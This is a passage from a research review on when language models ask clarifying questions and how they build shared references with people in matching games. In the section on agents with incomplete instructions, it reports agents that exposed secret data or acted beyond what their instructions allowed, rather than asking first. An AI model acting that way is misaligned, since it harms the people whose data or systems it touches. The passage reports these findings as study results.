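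The rule also assumes that the user's reply removes any chance of error. If a chance *r* remains, asking is worthwhile only when *(p − r)L > c*, and a vague question like "Can you tell me more?" may leave *r* almost as high as *p*. A chatbot can also cover both readings in one answer, though this gives the user more to read. Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* that decision theory of this kind could guide when models ask.

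A model that follows the rule has to notice that its guess might be wrong and then act on that.

### Recognising an ambiguous question

Su and Cardie (*Knowing but Not Showing*, 2026) tested separately whether models notice ambiguity and whether they act on it. They used 1,000 questions from the AmbigQA dataset, whose annotators had marked 575 as ambiguous and 425 as clear. For example, "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films. They tested ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Qwen family, dating from 2023 to 2025.

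In one test, ten models were simply asked to answer the questions. Seven answered more than 95% of the ambiguous ones, and the other three answered at least 86%. None asked for clarification on more than 5%. In the other test, the prompt explained what ambiguity is and told the models to judge whether each question was ambiguous. Nine of the ten correctly labeled most of the ambiguous questions. Su and Cardie conclude that models often recognize that a question is ambiguous but don't show it.

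The models also called many of the clear questions ambiguous, so "knowing" is too strong a word for these results. Balanced accuracy accounts for this by averaging the share of ambiguous questions that a model calls ambiguous and the share of clear questions that it calls clear. Guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Called ambiguous questions ambiguous | Called clear questions ambiguous | Balanced accuracy | Asked about ambiguous questions |
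|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 30% | 62% | 2.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 76% | 52% | 62% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 80% | 62% | 59% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4 | 15% | 6% | 55% | 0.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 69% | 62% | 54% | 4.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70% | 68% | 51% | 1.9% |

Across the ten models, balanced accuracy ranged from 51% to 62%. Qwen2.5-14B labeled ambiguous and unambiguous questions "ambiguous" at about the same rate. GPT-4.1 did only slightly better. Of the questions it labeled ambiguous, 66% actually were, compared with 57.5% of all questions in the dataset.

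GPT-4.1 may have called some clear questions ambiguous partly because the annotators mislabeled them, since almost any question leaves something open. But it also called 52% of AmbigQA's rewritten versions of the ambiguous questions ambiguous, although each was meant to have a single reading.

The low rates of asking need some care as well. The prompt told the models to answer, and a wrong guess about who played Annie costs next to nothing, so by the cost rule there was little reason to ask. More telling is that Claude 3.5 Haiku, which asked most, did so slightly more often about clear questions (5.4%) than about ambiguous ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more discriminating, with 0.2% against 2.3%. (One appendix table lists Claude 4.5 models instead of the 3.5 ones, so the versions are not entirely certain.)

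Su and Cardie also ran both tests with relevant Wikipedia passages added to the prompt. The passages raised the models' average accuracy from 46% to 55% on ambiguous questions and from 54% to 67% on clear ones. But nearly all the models asked for clarification even less often, although a passage about the films can't show which Annie the user means. GPT-4o called 80% of the ambiguous questions ambiguous without the passages and only 62% with them, apparently because having a source made a question look answerable.

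A model's answers to a question might reveal ambiguity better than its own judgment of whether the question is ambiguous. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Disambiguate*, made small changes to each question, such as replacing a word with a synonym, expanding "who's" to "who is" or adding "Hey so" at the front, and collected the model's answers to all the versions. If the answers disagree, the question is probably ambiguous.

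They avoided the obvious method of having a language model paraphrase the question, because a paraphrase tends to keep only one reading. For example, "Could you hand me the wine glasses?" is a good paraphrase of the host's request, but it removes the ambiguity.

Chen and colleagues tested three small open models, with 4 to 27 billion parameters. They measured how often each method gives a random ambiguous question a higher score than a random clear one, so guessing would get 0.5. On written questions, asking the model directly was little better than guessing, at 0.50 to 0.55, and the rewording method was somewhat better, at 0.50 to 0.65. The rewording method reached 0.79 on one set of questions about pictures.

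The method missed ambiguous questions when the model chose the same object every time, since the answers then agreed. It also flagged clear questions as ambiguous when they were hard for the model, such as counting things in a picture. The model might be wrong in both cases, but the user could have helped by answering a question only in the first. A system therefore has to separate doubt about what the user means from doubt about the world when deciding whether to ask, and disagreement between answers can come from either.

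### Two things that "it" could be

In *It Depends* (Ellinger and Groh, 2025), the ambiguity arises mid-conversation. The user has the model write one sentence each about a helicopter, an owl and a drum, then asks "Why can it fly?" Common sense rules out the drum, but "it" could still refer to the helicopter or the owl. The dataset has 227 conversations like this and 52 in which only one candidate remains.

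Ellinger and Groh counted a reply as correct if it asked which thing the user meant, hedged ("If you mean the owl…") or explained both. They also asked every question again with "Respond in simple language" added. The table gives the share of correct replies in English when two possible referents remained.

| Model | Ordinary question | With a request for simple language |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81% | 18% |
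| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 61% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15% | 12% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14% | 5% |

When only one candidate remained, every model was correct at least 90% of the time, partly because a reply that also discussed the drum still counted as correct.

The better models usually handled the ambiguity without asking. Averaged over five languages, GPT-4o hedged in 35% of its replies to ordinary questions and asked in 5%, and Qwen3-32B hedged in 41% and asked in 8%. Not asking can be reasonable, because two sentences can explain both meanings, the owl and the helicopter, and reading them is less work for the user than a round of questions.

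The actual failures were replies that explained the owl's wings but left out the helicopter. Which item a model left out depended partly on the order of the list. When the order varied, GPT-4o picked the last item 41% of the time and the middle one 25%.

A lack of knowledge doesn't easily explain GPT-4o's fall from 81% to 18%, since the question and the three objects were the same. The model could handle the ambiguity but mostly stopped doing so when it had to write simply. This is a problem because people who need simple language may also be less likely to notice that an answer has left something out. In the ordinary case, telling GPT-4o to use common sense first and ask for clarification if the question was still ambiguous lowered its score to 44%, because about half the time it settled on one candidate and ignored the other.

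### How often people ask

Shaikh and colleagues compared how often chat assistants and their users ask for clarification, which gives a human baseline for judging whether models ask too little. They examined 55,344 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with OpenAI's models, and 13,100 from Microsoft's Bing Chat, using GPT-4o mini to label the purpose of each turn. The assistants asked for clarification in 2% of their turns and the users in 6%. The paper bases its main claim, that language models are three times less likely than humans to initiate clarification, on these figures.

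But users and assistants have different jobs. To study people in the assistant's role, Shaikh and colleagues used MultiWOZ, a dataset in which one person plays the assistant and helps another with tasks such as booking a hotel. These human assistants also clarified in only 2% of their turns. The headline claim is therefore true of the people who use chatbots, but it doesn't show that a model asks for clarification less often than a person would in the same role.

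It doesn't show that they are equal, either. The MultiWOZ sample had 980 messages, half of them from assistants, so 2% of the assistants' messages is only about ten. Hotel bookings also leave less room for misunderstanding than the requests people type into a chatbot. Birhane and McGann report that people ask for clarification about every 84 seconds in everyday conversation. Assuming a turn lasts two to four seconds, that is roughly 2% to 5% of turns. A low rate is normal, so the rate matters less than whether listeners ask when they need to.

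Follow-up questions are better evidence of a difference. Users asked 15.6 times as many as the assistants did in the chatbot logs, but only 1.7 times as many in MultiWOZ. Some of these questions probably also serve as clarification. A human assistant who asks "Which night would you like?" is collecting missing context, even if the question is labeled a follow-up. The researchers' initial disagreements were mainly about whether a question was a follow-up or a clarification.

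Chatbots also said more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for human assistants. Someone who asks for a story may also get a plan for writing one. Like an answer that covers both the owl and the helicopter, this takes the user longer to read.

When a model guesses wrong, the user may also have to correct it in the next turn. Users corrected the chatbots in 18% of their turns, with remarks such as "I meant do it in JavaScript, not Python", but corrected human assistants in only 3%. In WildChat, the chance that a user's turn signalled a problem was 12% at the start of a conversation and 30% just after another such turn. Shaikh and colleagues infer that early failures lead to later ones, though difficult requests would produce the same pattern. If they are right, a wrong guess can cause problems beyond the first correction, so models should ask for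 missing context even when they are less likely to guess wrong.

### A benchmark made from real requests

Shaikh and colleagues built the RIFTS benchmark from 1,740 opening messages in WildChat. They trained a model to predict, from the opening message alone, whether the user's next turn would correct the assistant, clarify something, follow up or do none of these. They kept the messages with the most confident correct predictions. A model being tested passes if it asks for clarification where users had trouble, asks a follow-up question where users followed up, and does neither on the rest.

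The seven models tested, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 23% accuracy. They were right on 96% of the messages that needed no question and on about 2% of the others. About 24% of the messages needed no question, so a system that never asked one would have scored about 24%. The models' 23% average is what one would expect if they hardly ever asked.

Whether the models should have asked is less clear. "I need to remove a heart" plainly needs a question, since the user could be a surgeon or somebody editing a photo. But "What causes tailbone pain?" is also labeled as needing clarification, so a short list of causes counts as wrong in RIFTS, though it seems a reasonable reply. The labels come from what users did after talking to particular OpenAI models, and the predictor behind them was only moderately accurate across all messages (0.61, where 0.5 is guessing).

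In a further test, the researchers used a predictor to decide when to add an instruction to ask, which raised Llama 3.1 8B to 54%. A similar predictor had chosen the test messages, so this figure probably overstates how well the method works. Still, the result shows that a small model will ask when a separate predictor triggers the instruction.

### Agents with incomplete instructions

A wrong guess does more harm when a model acts instead of just answering. An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps. It runs inside a harness, a program that supplies the tools and manages what the model receives. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in four harnesses on 48 computer tasks. The models were two versions each of GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek V4, plus GLM-5.3. The researchers didn't test GPT-6, though they used it to polish the paper.

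Each task had a complete version and six incomplete ones, in which information about the goal, the context (such as which file to use) or the constraints (such as which data the agent may not open) was either ambiguous or missing. The agents asked a question in 8.5% to 10.7% of the incomplete runs in three of the harnesses (the software around the model), and in 26.6% in the fourth, NullClaw. The same five models ran in all four, so how often a model asks depends a good deal on the harness.

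Nobody replied to the agents' questions. To estimate what replies would have been worth, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run that contained a question with the same system's average result on the complete task:

$$J^{\text{clar}} = (1 - C)\,J + C\,F$$

*J* is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if not, *C* is 1 if the agent asked, and *F* is the success rate with complete instructions. Success means finishing the task without breaking any of its constraints.

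| Instructions | Finished the task | Succeeded | Estimated success with replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77% | 77% | – |
| Ambiguous goal | 26% | 25% | 32% |
| Missing goal | 14% | 13% | 37% |
| Ambiguous context | 30% | 28% | 34% |
| Missing context | 21% | 19% | 29% |
| Ambiguous constraints | 72% | 34% | 37% |
| Missing constraints | 78% | 0% | 3% |

Replies would have helped most when the goal was missing. In one such run, GLM-5.3 had to set permissions on a shared folder. It read the policy and then, as the cost rule recommends, changed nothing and asked for "the desired permission configuration and required final action".

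The agents rarely asked about constraints, although mistakes there can do the most damage. With missing constraints, GLM-5.3 in the Codex harness finished the task but exposed secret or internal data in 84% of runs. The 0% in the table is harsh, because the agents had no way of knowing some of the rules they broke. Ambiguous constraints are a fairer test, because the instructions mentioned limits but left their extent unclear. Success still fell by more than half. The agents seem much less likely to ask when they can continue but perhaps shouldn't than when they can't continue at all.

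*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) found that when three widely used programming agents, Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode, were given vague instructions for maintaining live computer systems, they sometimes acted on the wrong target or did more than the instructions allowed. The wrong-target actions came mainly from uncertainty about the target.

Asking a clarifying question also takes little work compared with writing a long research report. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested three agents that search the web and write reports with citations. They removed details from research questions, such as the population or the precise technical term, and scored each report against the original question. They chose which details to remove by studying how three junior researchers had revised their own queries, so the gaps are realistic.

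When all such details were missing, GPT-5.4 with search tools asked for clarification in 13% to 18% of runs, depending on the set of questions. The other two agents, DR Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch, asked in at most 2%. In more than half of its runs, GPT-5.4 showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing. Its average score on one set of questions fell from 0.61 to 0.22.

The reports didn't look any worse, because their citations supported the claims about as well as before. In one example, the original question was about using a drug to control bleeding after a tonsil operation. Without the mention of the operation, DR Tulu wrote mostly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score halved. A user who had forgotten to mention the operation would notice that the report was about the wrong kind of bleeding, but might not notice the effect of leaving out a country or a date.

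The agents more often stated an assumption and carried on than asked for the missing context. Reports with a stated assumption usually lost more quality than those from runs where the agent noticed nothing missing. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may notice mainly the worst gaps, in which case the severity of the gaps would explain the poorer reports, rather than the assumptions.

### Training models to ask

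Prompting alone tends to produce the wrong questions or too many of them. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompted models either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. Their training method rewards a model for asking when a query is ambiguous, and also for how much the user's reply helps. If *q* is the query, *u* the user's reply and *a* the correct answer, the second reward depends on

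$$\log P(a \mid q, u) - \log P(a \mid q)$$

In the glasses example, suppose the model gives drinking glasses a probability of 80% before it asks. If it asks "Wine glasses or spectacles?", the reply raises this to 99%, a gain of about 0.3 bits. If it asks "Could you clarify?", the user may only reply "The glasses, please", which adds no information.

Training can make models ask for missing context more often. *CLEAT* (2026) describes an agent trained to ask that did so on 85.6% of vague instructions. Across vague and complete instructions together, it correctly decided whether to ask 84% of the time.

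Ellinger and Groh trained Llama 3.1 8B on 1,388 pairs of better and worse replies. In conversations where "it" could refer to either of two things, the share of correct replies rose from 13% to 96%. Before training, the model answered directly 92% of the time. Afterwards, it asked for clarification 60% of the time and hedged in most of the other cases. The training examples all involved things that can fly, but the improvement carried over to conversations about things that swim, climb trees or taste sweet. This suggests that a text-only model can learn to ask for clarification.

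Learning when to ask was harder. After training, the model also asked and hedged much more when only one candidate made sense, so it would be more likely to ask whether the user meant the helicopter or the drum.

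## Whether sight and a live partner close the gap

Unlike a text-only model, a vision-language model can see which glasses are on the table in a photograph. Seeing what a partner is describing should help models a lot if their difficulties come mainly from missing perception, and less if they come from trouble coordinating with the partner. Researchers have tested this mostly with a game that psychologists have used since the 1960s.

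### The matching task

In *Referring as a collaborative process*, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) seated eight pairs of students at tables with an opaque screen between partners. Both partners had the same 12 cards showing tangrams, which are black figures made from seven simple shapes. One student, the director, had the cards in a set order, and the other, the matcher, had to put hers in the same order. They could talk as much as they liked. Each pair played six rounds, with a new order every time, and the pairs misplaced only 2% of the cards overall.

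The figures have no names, so the director's first description of each is a proposal for how to refer to it. One director began with "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front" and had shortened this to "the ice skater" by the fourth round. On average, directors used 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the sixth.

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs describe this as a process of presentation and acceptance. The director presents a description, and the matcher accepts it by saying "okay" or letting the director go on. She can also reject it ("Which one?") or supply part of it herself. When one director hesitated over the last figure, the matcher suggested "Chair", and the director adopted it. A single description and a simple acceptance were enough for 18% of the figures in the first round and 84% in the sixth.

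Clark and another psychologist, Susan Brennan, later called such an agreement a conceptual pact. It is temporary and applies only to the two partners who made it. Someone who walked in during the last round and heard "the ice skater" might not know which of several figures with outstretched limbs was meant, but the partners would know from their earlier talk.

Descriptions might also get shorter because the matcher has fewer cards left to choose from as a round goes on. In the first round, each card took 4.6 fewer words than the one before it. But in the sixth round the difference was only 0.4 words, although the number of remaining cards fell in the same way. By then the partners had names that worked however many cards were left. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs also cite an earlier finding that speakers shorten their descriptions only if the listener can answer.

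### Twelve baskets

In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (2026), Zeng, Li and colleagues, including Brennan, ran the task online with people and GPT-5.2, the newest leading model when they chose it. (An LVLM is a large vision-language model.) The director saw 12 baskets in a set order and described them in a typed chat to the matcher, who saw the same baskets mixed with several others. Partners kept their roles for four rounds, with the same baskets in a different order each time. Most baskets have no name more specific than "basket", so the partners had to invent descriptions.

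The 89 pairs covered every combination of person and model. The changes in the table are average trends per round.

| Director | Matcher | Pairs | Accuracy in round 1 | Change in accuracy | Change in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 32 | about 80% | +4.0 points | −75 |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 18 | 92% | −5.3 points | no clear change |
| GPT-5.2 | Person | 17 | about 85% | −15.3 points | no clear change |
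| Person | GPT-5.2 | 22 | lowest of the four | no clear change | no clear change |

Human pairs ended above 90% and formed pacts much as Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's students had. One pair settled on "scary rodent". Another called a difficult basket "the one we worked hard on last time", which identifies the basket only if both partners remember the effort.

Pairs of models started better than people but fell to 77% by the fourth round. They used about three times as many words as people in the first round and never became briefer. When GPT-5.2 was the matcher, it tended to repeat the whole description back, as in "the tall open cylindrical hamper-style basket with two small loop handles", while human matchers typed "ok" or "got it".

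People guided by GPT-5.2 lost about 15 percentage points a round, a rate that would leave them near 40% by the end. In one game, the matcher needed several questions to identify a bucket-shaped basket with a thin band under its rim, but got it right in the first two rounds. In the third round, the model described a basket with a cat's face instead. In the fourth, it described a basket that was already in place, and when the matcher pointed this out, the model replied "Got it" and treated that basket as the right answer.

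People who directed the model typed and read the most. One of them picked up GPT-5.2's mention of a rabbit basket's little feet and eventually typed just "the front facing rabbit with feet". GPT-5.2 confirmed the choice and mentioned the red eyes again. Human matchers rated how much the collaboration improved during the game, giving human directors an average of 4.9 out of 5 and GPT-5.2 an average of 2.1.

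### Whether GPT-5.2 can build common ground

Zeng and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.2 "showed no hint of any ability to build common ground". Their experiment is good evidence that the model was a bad partner for people in this setting, but much weaker evidence about what it can do, partly because the researchers had turned off its reasoning to keep replies quick. They later ran a few more games between two copies of GPT-5.2 with reasoning on, at most two for each setting.

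| Reasoning | Accuracy in rounds 1 to 4 | Words in round 1 | Words in round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (main experiment) | 92%, 90%, 84%, 77% | 1,355 | 1,384 |
| Low | 100%, 92%, 100%, 92% | 1,232 | 1,134 |
| Medium | 92%, 92%, 100%, 92% | 1,287 | 1,467 |
| High | 92%, 92%, 83%, 100% | 1,981 | 1,809 |

The steady decline disappeared. Zeng and colleagues still count these games as showing no common ground, because accuracy didn't rise from round to round. But a pair that gets 11 or 12 of the 12 baskets right at the start has almost no room to improve. With high reasoning, the descriptions also shrank from 663 words in the first round to 327 in the fourth, although the conversation as a whole stayed long. One or two games can't establish a trend, but they hint at the ability.

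Some of the lost accuracy in the main experiment also had little to do with common ground. In later rounds, GPT-5.2 sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order, which could cause errors even when both partners agreed on what to call every basket.

The instructions may have made the repetition worse. Each round's message to the model included the line "Previous round feedback shows DIFFERENT baskets", though the baskets were the same and only their order had changed. Another line did mention the new order, so GPT-5.2 had conflicting information about whether its old descriptions still applied. The instructions also encouraged the director to get each placement confirmed and had the matcher announce what it had placed, which accounts for some of the repetition but not all of it. When the researchers removed most of the rules about communication, the models still used 1,055 words in the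 first round and 1,173 in the fourth.

The extra games leave out the most important case, because none of them paired a reasoning model with a person.

### Pairs of models and mixed pairs

Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, found the opposite for pairs of models. They tested GPT-5 with low reasoning in October 2025, using a simpler game with ten tangrams. Partners took turns as director. The matcher could choose a figure but not reply, and both partners then saw whether the choice was right. Each figure came up once per block, for five blocks.

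| Pair | Accuracy in block 1 | Accuracy in block 5 | Words per description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 20, falling to 6 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 58, falling to 56 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | about 70% | about 30 by block 5 |

Two copies of GPT-5 at first misunderstood each other nearly half the time, but within a few blocks they hardly ever did. They must have been using what had happened earlier in the game, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that such models can't build on a shared history. Feedback after every choice probably made this easier than in the basket game, where feedback came only after each round.

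The two teams also measured reuse of words differently. If *A* is the set of words in a pair's previous description of a figure and *B* is the set in the new one, the measures are essentially

$$\text{Zeng: } \frac{|A \cap B|}{|B|} \qquad\qquad \text{Jones: } \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Suppose a pair shortens "leaping dancer, diamond head" to "leaping dancer". Every word in the new description appeared in the old one, so the first measure gives 100%. The second gives 50%, because dropped words lower the score. Jones and colleagues report about twice as much overlap for pairs of models as for pairs of people, but part of that gap arises because people leave words out, as successful partners usually do.

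People mostly described the figures by what they resembled, such as an ice skater, while GPT-5 listed triangles and the directions they pointed in. In a second experiment, the researchers therefore instructed GPT-5 to use short comparisons and to shorten them as the game went on. Its messages became as short as people's, and 59% of its partners took it for a human. Accuracy in pairs of a person and GPT-5 rose only slightly and stayed well below that of human pairs. Two copies of GPT-5 with the same instructions did very well with descriptions like "leaping dancer".

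GPT-5 could be brief and could agree on a name, but it had trouble agreeing with a person. Jones and colleagues suggest that partners need similar ways of seeing the figures before they can build on each other's descriptions. That supports the view that shared experience matters, but not that it has to be bodily, since two copies of a model evidently share enough. Zeng and colleagues' other games fit this explanation. When they paired GPT-5.2 with Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.5, fourth-round accuracy was between 8% and 63%, although each pairing again played only one or two games, with little or no reasoning.

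Two copies of a model might use the same words even if they had never played together. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*. They had 45 pairs of GPT-5 models, set to high reasoning, play a tangram game and compared them with recordings of 42 human pairs playing a similar one. The models succeeded in 95% of rounds and the people in nearly all of them. Over the game, people cut their descriptions to about 30% of the original length, while the models cut theirs to about 90%.

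The researchers then made artificial pairs by matching a round from one pair with a round from another pair about the same figure at a similar stage. Both speakers had described the figure before, but not to each other. If shared wording comes from a pact, it should mostly disappear in the artificial pairs, and for people it did. About a fifth of the turns in real human pairs contained shared wording, while such turns were rare in the artificial pairs. For GPT-5, 98% of turns contained shared wording in both real and artificial pairs.

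This is good evidence that the models' shared vocabulary didn't depend on their history together, but weaker evidence that they had no pacts at all. GPT-5's turns averaged about 59 tokens, compared with 7 for people, and two descriptions of that length will almost always share a phrase, so the measure could hardly show an effect of history. When Wang and colleagues measured how much wording partners reused as the game went on, the real pairs of models scored slightly higher in the middle rounds. The models also had fewer chances to form pacts, because a game ended as soon as a director gave away the target's label. They referred to the same figure 1.7 times on average, compared with 3.9 for people.

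The studies agree that these models don't shorten their descriptions much on their own. Whether that counts as a failure depends on who is reading. People save effort by saying "the ice skater". Extra words take a model almost no effort to write, and another model can read them just as easily, but a person has to read all 59 words.

### Following other people's pacts

Understanding a pact may be easier than making one. *Context informs pragmatic interpretation in vision–language models* (Tan, Prystawski and colleagues, 2025) tested four open models, including Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 2.5 VL 32B, on descriptions that people had written in earlier tangram games. The models had to choose the figure being described from a set of 12, so guessing would be right 8% of the time. The researchers varied what the models could read first.

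- With no earlier rounds, the models were only slightly better than guessing.
- With earlier rounds from the same game, they reached about 80%.
- With earlier rounds from other people's games, they reached 30% to 50%.
- With the same game's rounds but every earlier mention of the target removed, they again did badly.

The models had therefore learned how a particular group talked as well as how the game worked. People who read the same games did well from the start and needed the history much less. They also got less feedback, since they learned only whether their own choice was right, while the models saw the right answer to every earlier round.

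A model could get much of this benefit without looking at the figures. Each figure kept the same letter throughout, so if "the ice skater" had meant figure C before, the model only had to find the phrase and answer C again.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication*, made that shortcut harder by shuffling the pictures before each round. They gave seven models transcripts of ten human pairs matching photographs of dogs and baskets. Stony Brook University had recorded the conversations in 2001 and never published them, so the models can't have trained on them. The original matchers got everything right. The best result for a model was 76.5%, from Gemini 2.0 Flash, and none of the seven improved consistently over the rounds. (Human overhearers in Schober and Clark's older experiment rose from about 80% to 90%, though with different pictures.)

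In follow-up tests, giving GPT-4o one description at a time instead of the whole conversation raised its score for dogs by 16 points, which suggests that it could often recognise a dog but had trouble following ten in a row. Giving it all four conversations at once lowered its scores in the later rounds by 14 to 26 points. Telling it the right answers after each round made no clear difference, whereas Tan and colleagues found a large benefit. The most likely explanation is that linking a phrase to a letter is much easier than finding the same basket again in a rearranged picture. But the studies also used different models and pictures, and newer models may well do better at both tasks.

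### Seeing the same board

In the basket game, the director never saw what the matcher had placed. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) varied whether the partner giving instructions could see the other's work. Forty people each worked with GPT-4.1 on puzzles in which a helper sees a pattern of four pieces and a worker builds it from a set of 24. The person was the helper in half of the pairs and the worker in the other half. In half of the games, the helper also received a picture of the worker's board after each message.

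Sight could reveal mistakes directly, or it could change how hard the partners work to understand each other, and this design separates the two effects. In earlier experiments, pairs of people who lost the shared view made up for it by describing pieces in more detail and asking for more confirmation.

The shared view helped pairs complete significantly more puzzles correctly. The result combines both roles, so some of the improvement probably came from people spotting the model's mistakes. But when GPT-4.1 could see the board, it also corrected its partner about as often as human helpers did, so it was making some use of the picture.

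Pairs of a person and GPT-4.1 didn't compensate when they lacked a view of the board. They used about as many words as pairs with the view, and they clarified and corrected each other less, even though they needed to do so more. One exchange suggests why people stopped trying. A worker asked "is that right?", and GPT-4.1 replied that it couldn't see the board and went on to the next piece instead of asking the worker to describe the board.

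Pairs also did not improve over the four puzzles, with or without the view, even though the same pieces came up again. In one game, a person had the model rotate a striped piece by 90 degrees and had to repeat the correction when the piece appeared in the next puzzle. People did most of the adapting. GPT-4.1 referred to pieces by identification numbers as well as descriptions, and some people began typing things like "put ID0 on 0,0", a sort of conceptual pact in which only the human made concessions.

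These results support the coordination view's claim that sight doesn't make models do the work of conversational grounding, but not its stronger prediction that images alone help little. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and Poelitz and colleagues warn against generalising from it. They also had no human pairs of their own for comparison.

### Pointing and robots

Nobody could point in any of these games. Poelitz and colleagues cite puzzle experiments by Robert Kraut and others in which pairs of people with a shared view of the puzzle used fewer words and more expressions like "that one" and "there". In the earlier example of Maria and the two baskets, a vision-language model could in principle work out from a photograph which basket she was pointing at.

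A photograph still doesn't provide physical co-presence. Maria can look at a colleague's eyes to see whether he has followed her finger, but she can't check a model that has received a picture this way. The partners' views may also not match. Poelitz and colleagues describe an experiment in which seeing the work area helped people keep track of a task even when the two views were misaligned, but didn't help them talk about it. Zeng and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Tang, Mao and Suhr in which models did worse than people as both speaker and listener when the two stood at different places in a virtual scene.

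A robot that hears "put it there" must find the speaker's hand, work out from its own position where the finger is pointing, and decide whether "there" is the shelf or the box on the shelf. Typed games with numbered pictures require none of these steps, so a model's score in them is a poor guide to how well a robot would do.

### When the whole scene is available

Some of the failures in these games are still partly visual, such as losing track of a basket in a rearranged picture. The failures that remain when a model has all the information about the scene concern the partner. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) isolates one of them in a building game. The models received the exact position and colour of every block as text, so their errors could not be visual.

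The instructions came from two invented speakers, Pia and Lisa. Twelve of each speaker's 20 instructions were underspecified. For example, a speaker might ask for three blue blocks and then for "two blocks" beside them. Most people assume the two blocks should also be blue. This kind of assumption was always right for Pia but wrong for Lisa in eight of the twelve cases. The models learned the intended result after each attempt, so they could work out which speaker to trust.

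A correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and a question lost 5. A mistake is therefore 20 points worse than a success, so under the rule from the previous section, a question is worthwhile when the chance of a mistake is above 25%. A builder should question Lisa but not Pia. The scores below are for the 24 underspecified instructions and assume that a builder who doesn't ask makes the usual assumption, and that one who asks then builds correctly.

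| Strategy | Pia | Lisa | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 120 | −40 | 80 |
| Always ask | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Ask only Lisa | 120 | 60 | 180 |

Nobody could score the full 180, because a player has to make a few mistakes to learn what Lisa is like. But none of the three models came close to the third strategy. Gemini 2.5 Pro asked about nearly every underspecified instruction, averaging 11.75 questions to Pia and 12 to Lisa. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 8.5 and 9.5. GPT-5.1 asked either speaker almost no questions and had the lowest accuracy, at 73%.

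People distinguished between the speakers somewhat better, though the comparison is loose. In a version of the game where questions carried no penalty and went unanswered, half of the participants still asked at least one. They asked questions about 37% of Lisa's instructions and 28% of Pia's.

The models had detected at least some of the difference between the speakers. In a separate experiment, Bila and colleagues had them rate their confidence in each structure from 1 to 4. All three were less confident about underspecified instructions from Lisa than from Pia, by 0.6 points for GPT-5.1, 0.3 for Gemini and 0.1 for Claude. They remained confident about Lisa's complete instructions, so they weren't simply treating her as unreliable. GPT-5.1's ratings distinguished the two speakers best, but it never asked Lisa a question when it was able to.

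## Whether training or missing experience causes the failures

Missing perception can't explain why GPT-5.1 never asked Lisa a question in the building game, because it already had the position of every block. Its training may not have taught it to ask questions when its confidence is low.

A simple test helps to separate the two causes. If a failure disappears after a change in training that adds no perception or bodily experience, then missing experience didn't make the failure unavoidable. The test works in only one direction, because a failure that remains might need experience or might just need better training. It also concerns only the model's own experience, since the people who write training text have bodies. (Turning on GPT-5.2's reasoning, which stopped its decline in the basket game, added no perception either, though it isn't a change in training.)

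### Preference training and grounding acts

In much post-training, raters compare two replies to the same message, and training makes the preferred kind of reply more probable. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) examined how this affects conversational grounding in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*. They counted three "grounding acts": clarifying questions, follow-up questions, and messages that only acknowledge what the other person said, such as "I see". Putting "OK" in front of a question helps to tell the two kinds apart, because it sounds natural before a follow-up question ("OK, are you happy about the new position?") but odd before a clarifying one ("OK, do you mean a head girl?").

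One study took 100 conversations each from emotional support, English lessons and appeals for charity donations. At each turn by the supporter, teacher or persuader, GPT-3.5 received the real conversation so far and wrote its own next message. On average, its messages were 77.5% less likely than people's to contain a grounding act, such as a clarifying question or an acknowledgement. In the emotional support chats, people asked a clarifying question in 3% of their messages and GPT-3.5 never did. The counting rules may explain part of the gap. Each message got only one label, and an acknowledgement counted only if the message did nothing else. A long reply that began "I understand" and then gave advice didn't qualify.

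OpenAI doesn't publish enough about its training to show where the gap comes from, so Shaikh and colleagues trained an open model, Mistral 7B. They trained it first on examples of instructions and answers, then on UltraFeedback, a synthetic dataset of preferences. They repeated the emotional support test with ten copies saved during each stage. The table also gives agreement, which is high only if the model uses an act at the same points in a conversation as the person did (0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

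| | Follow-up questions | Acknowledgements | Clarifying questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people's messages | 27.9% | 12.9% | 3.1% |
| Share of Mistral's, after instruction examples | 20.0% | 12.1% | 0.5% |
| Share of Mistral's, after preference training | 16.0% | 19.1% | 0.9% |
| Agreement between people | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Agreement with Mistral, after instruction examples | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
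| Agreement with Mistral, after preference training | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.10 |

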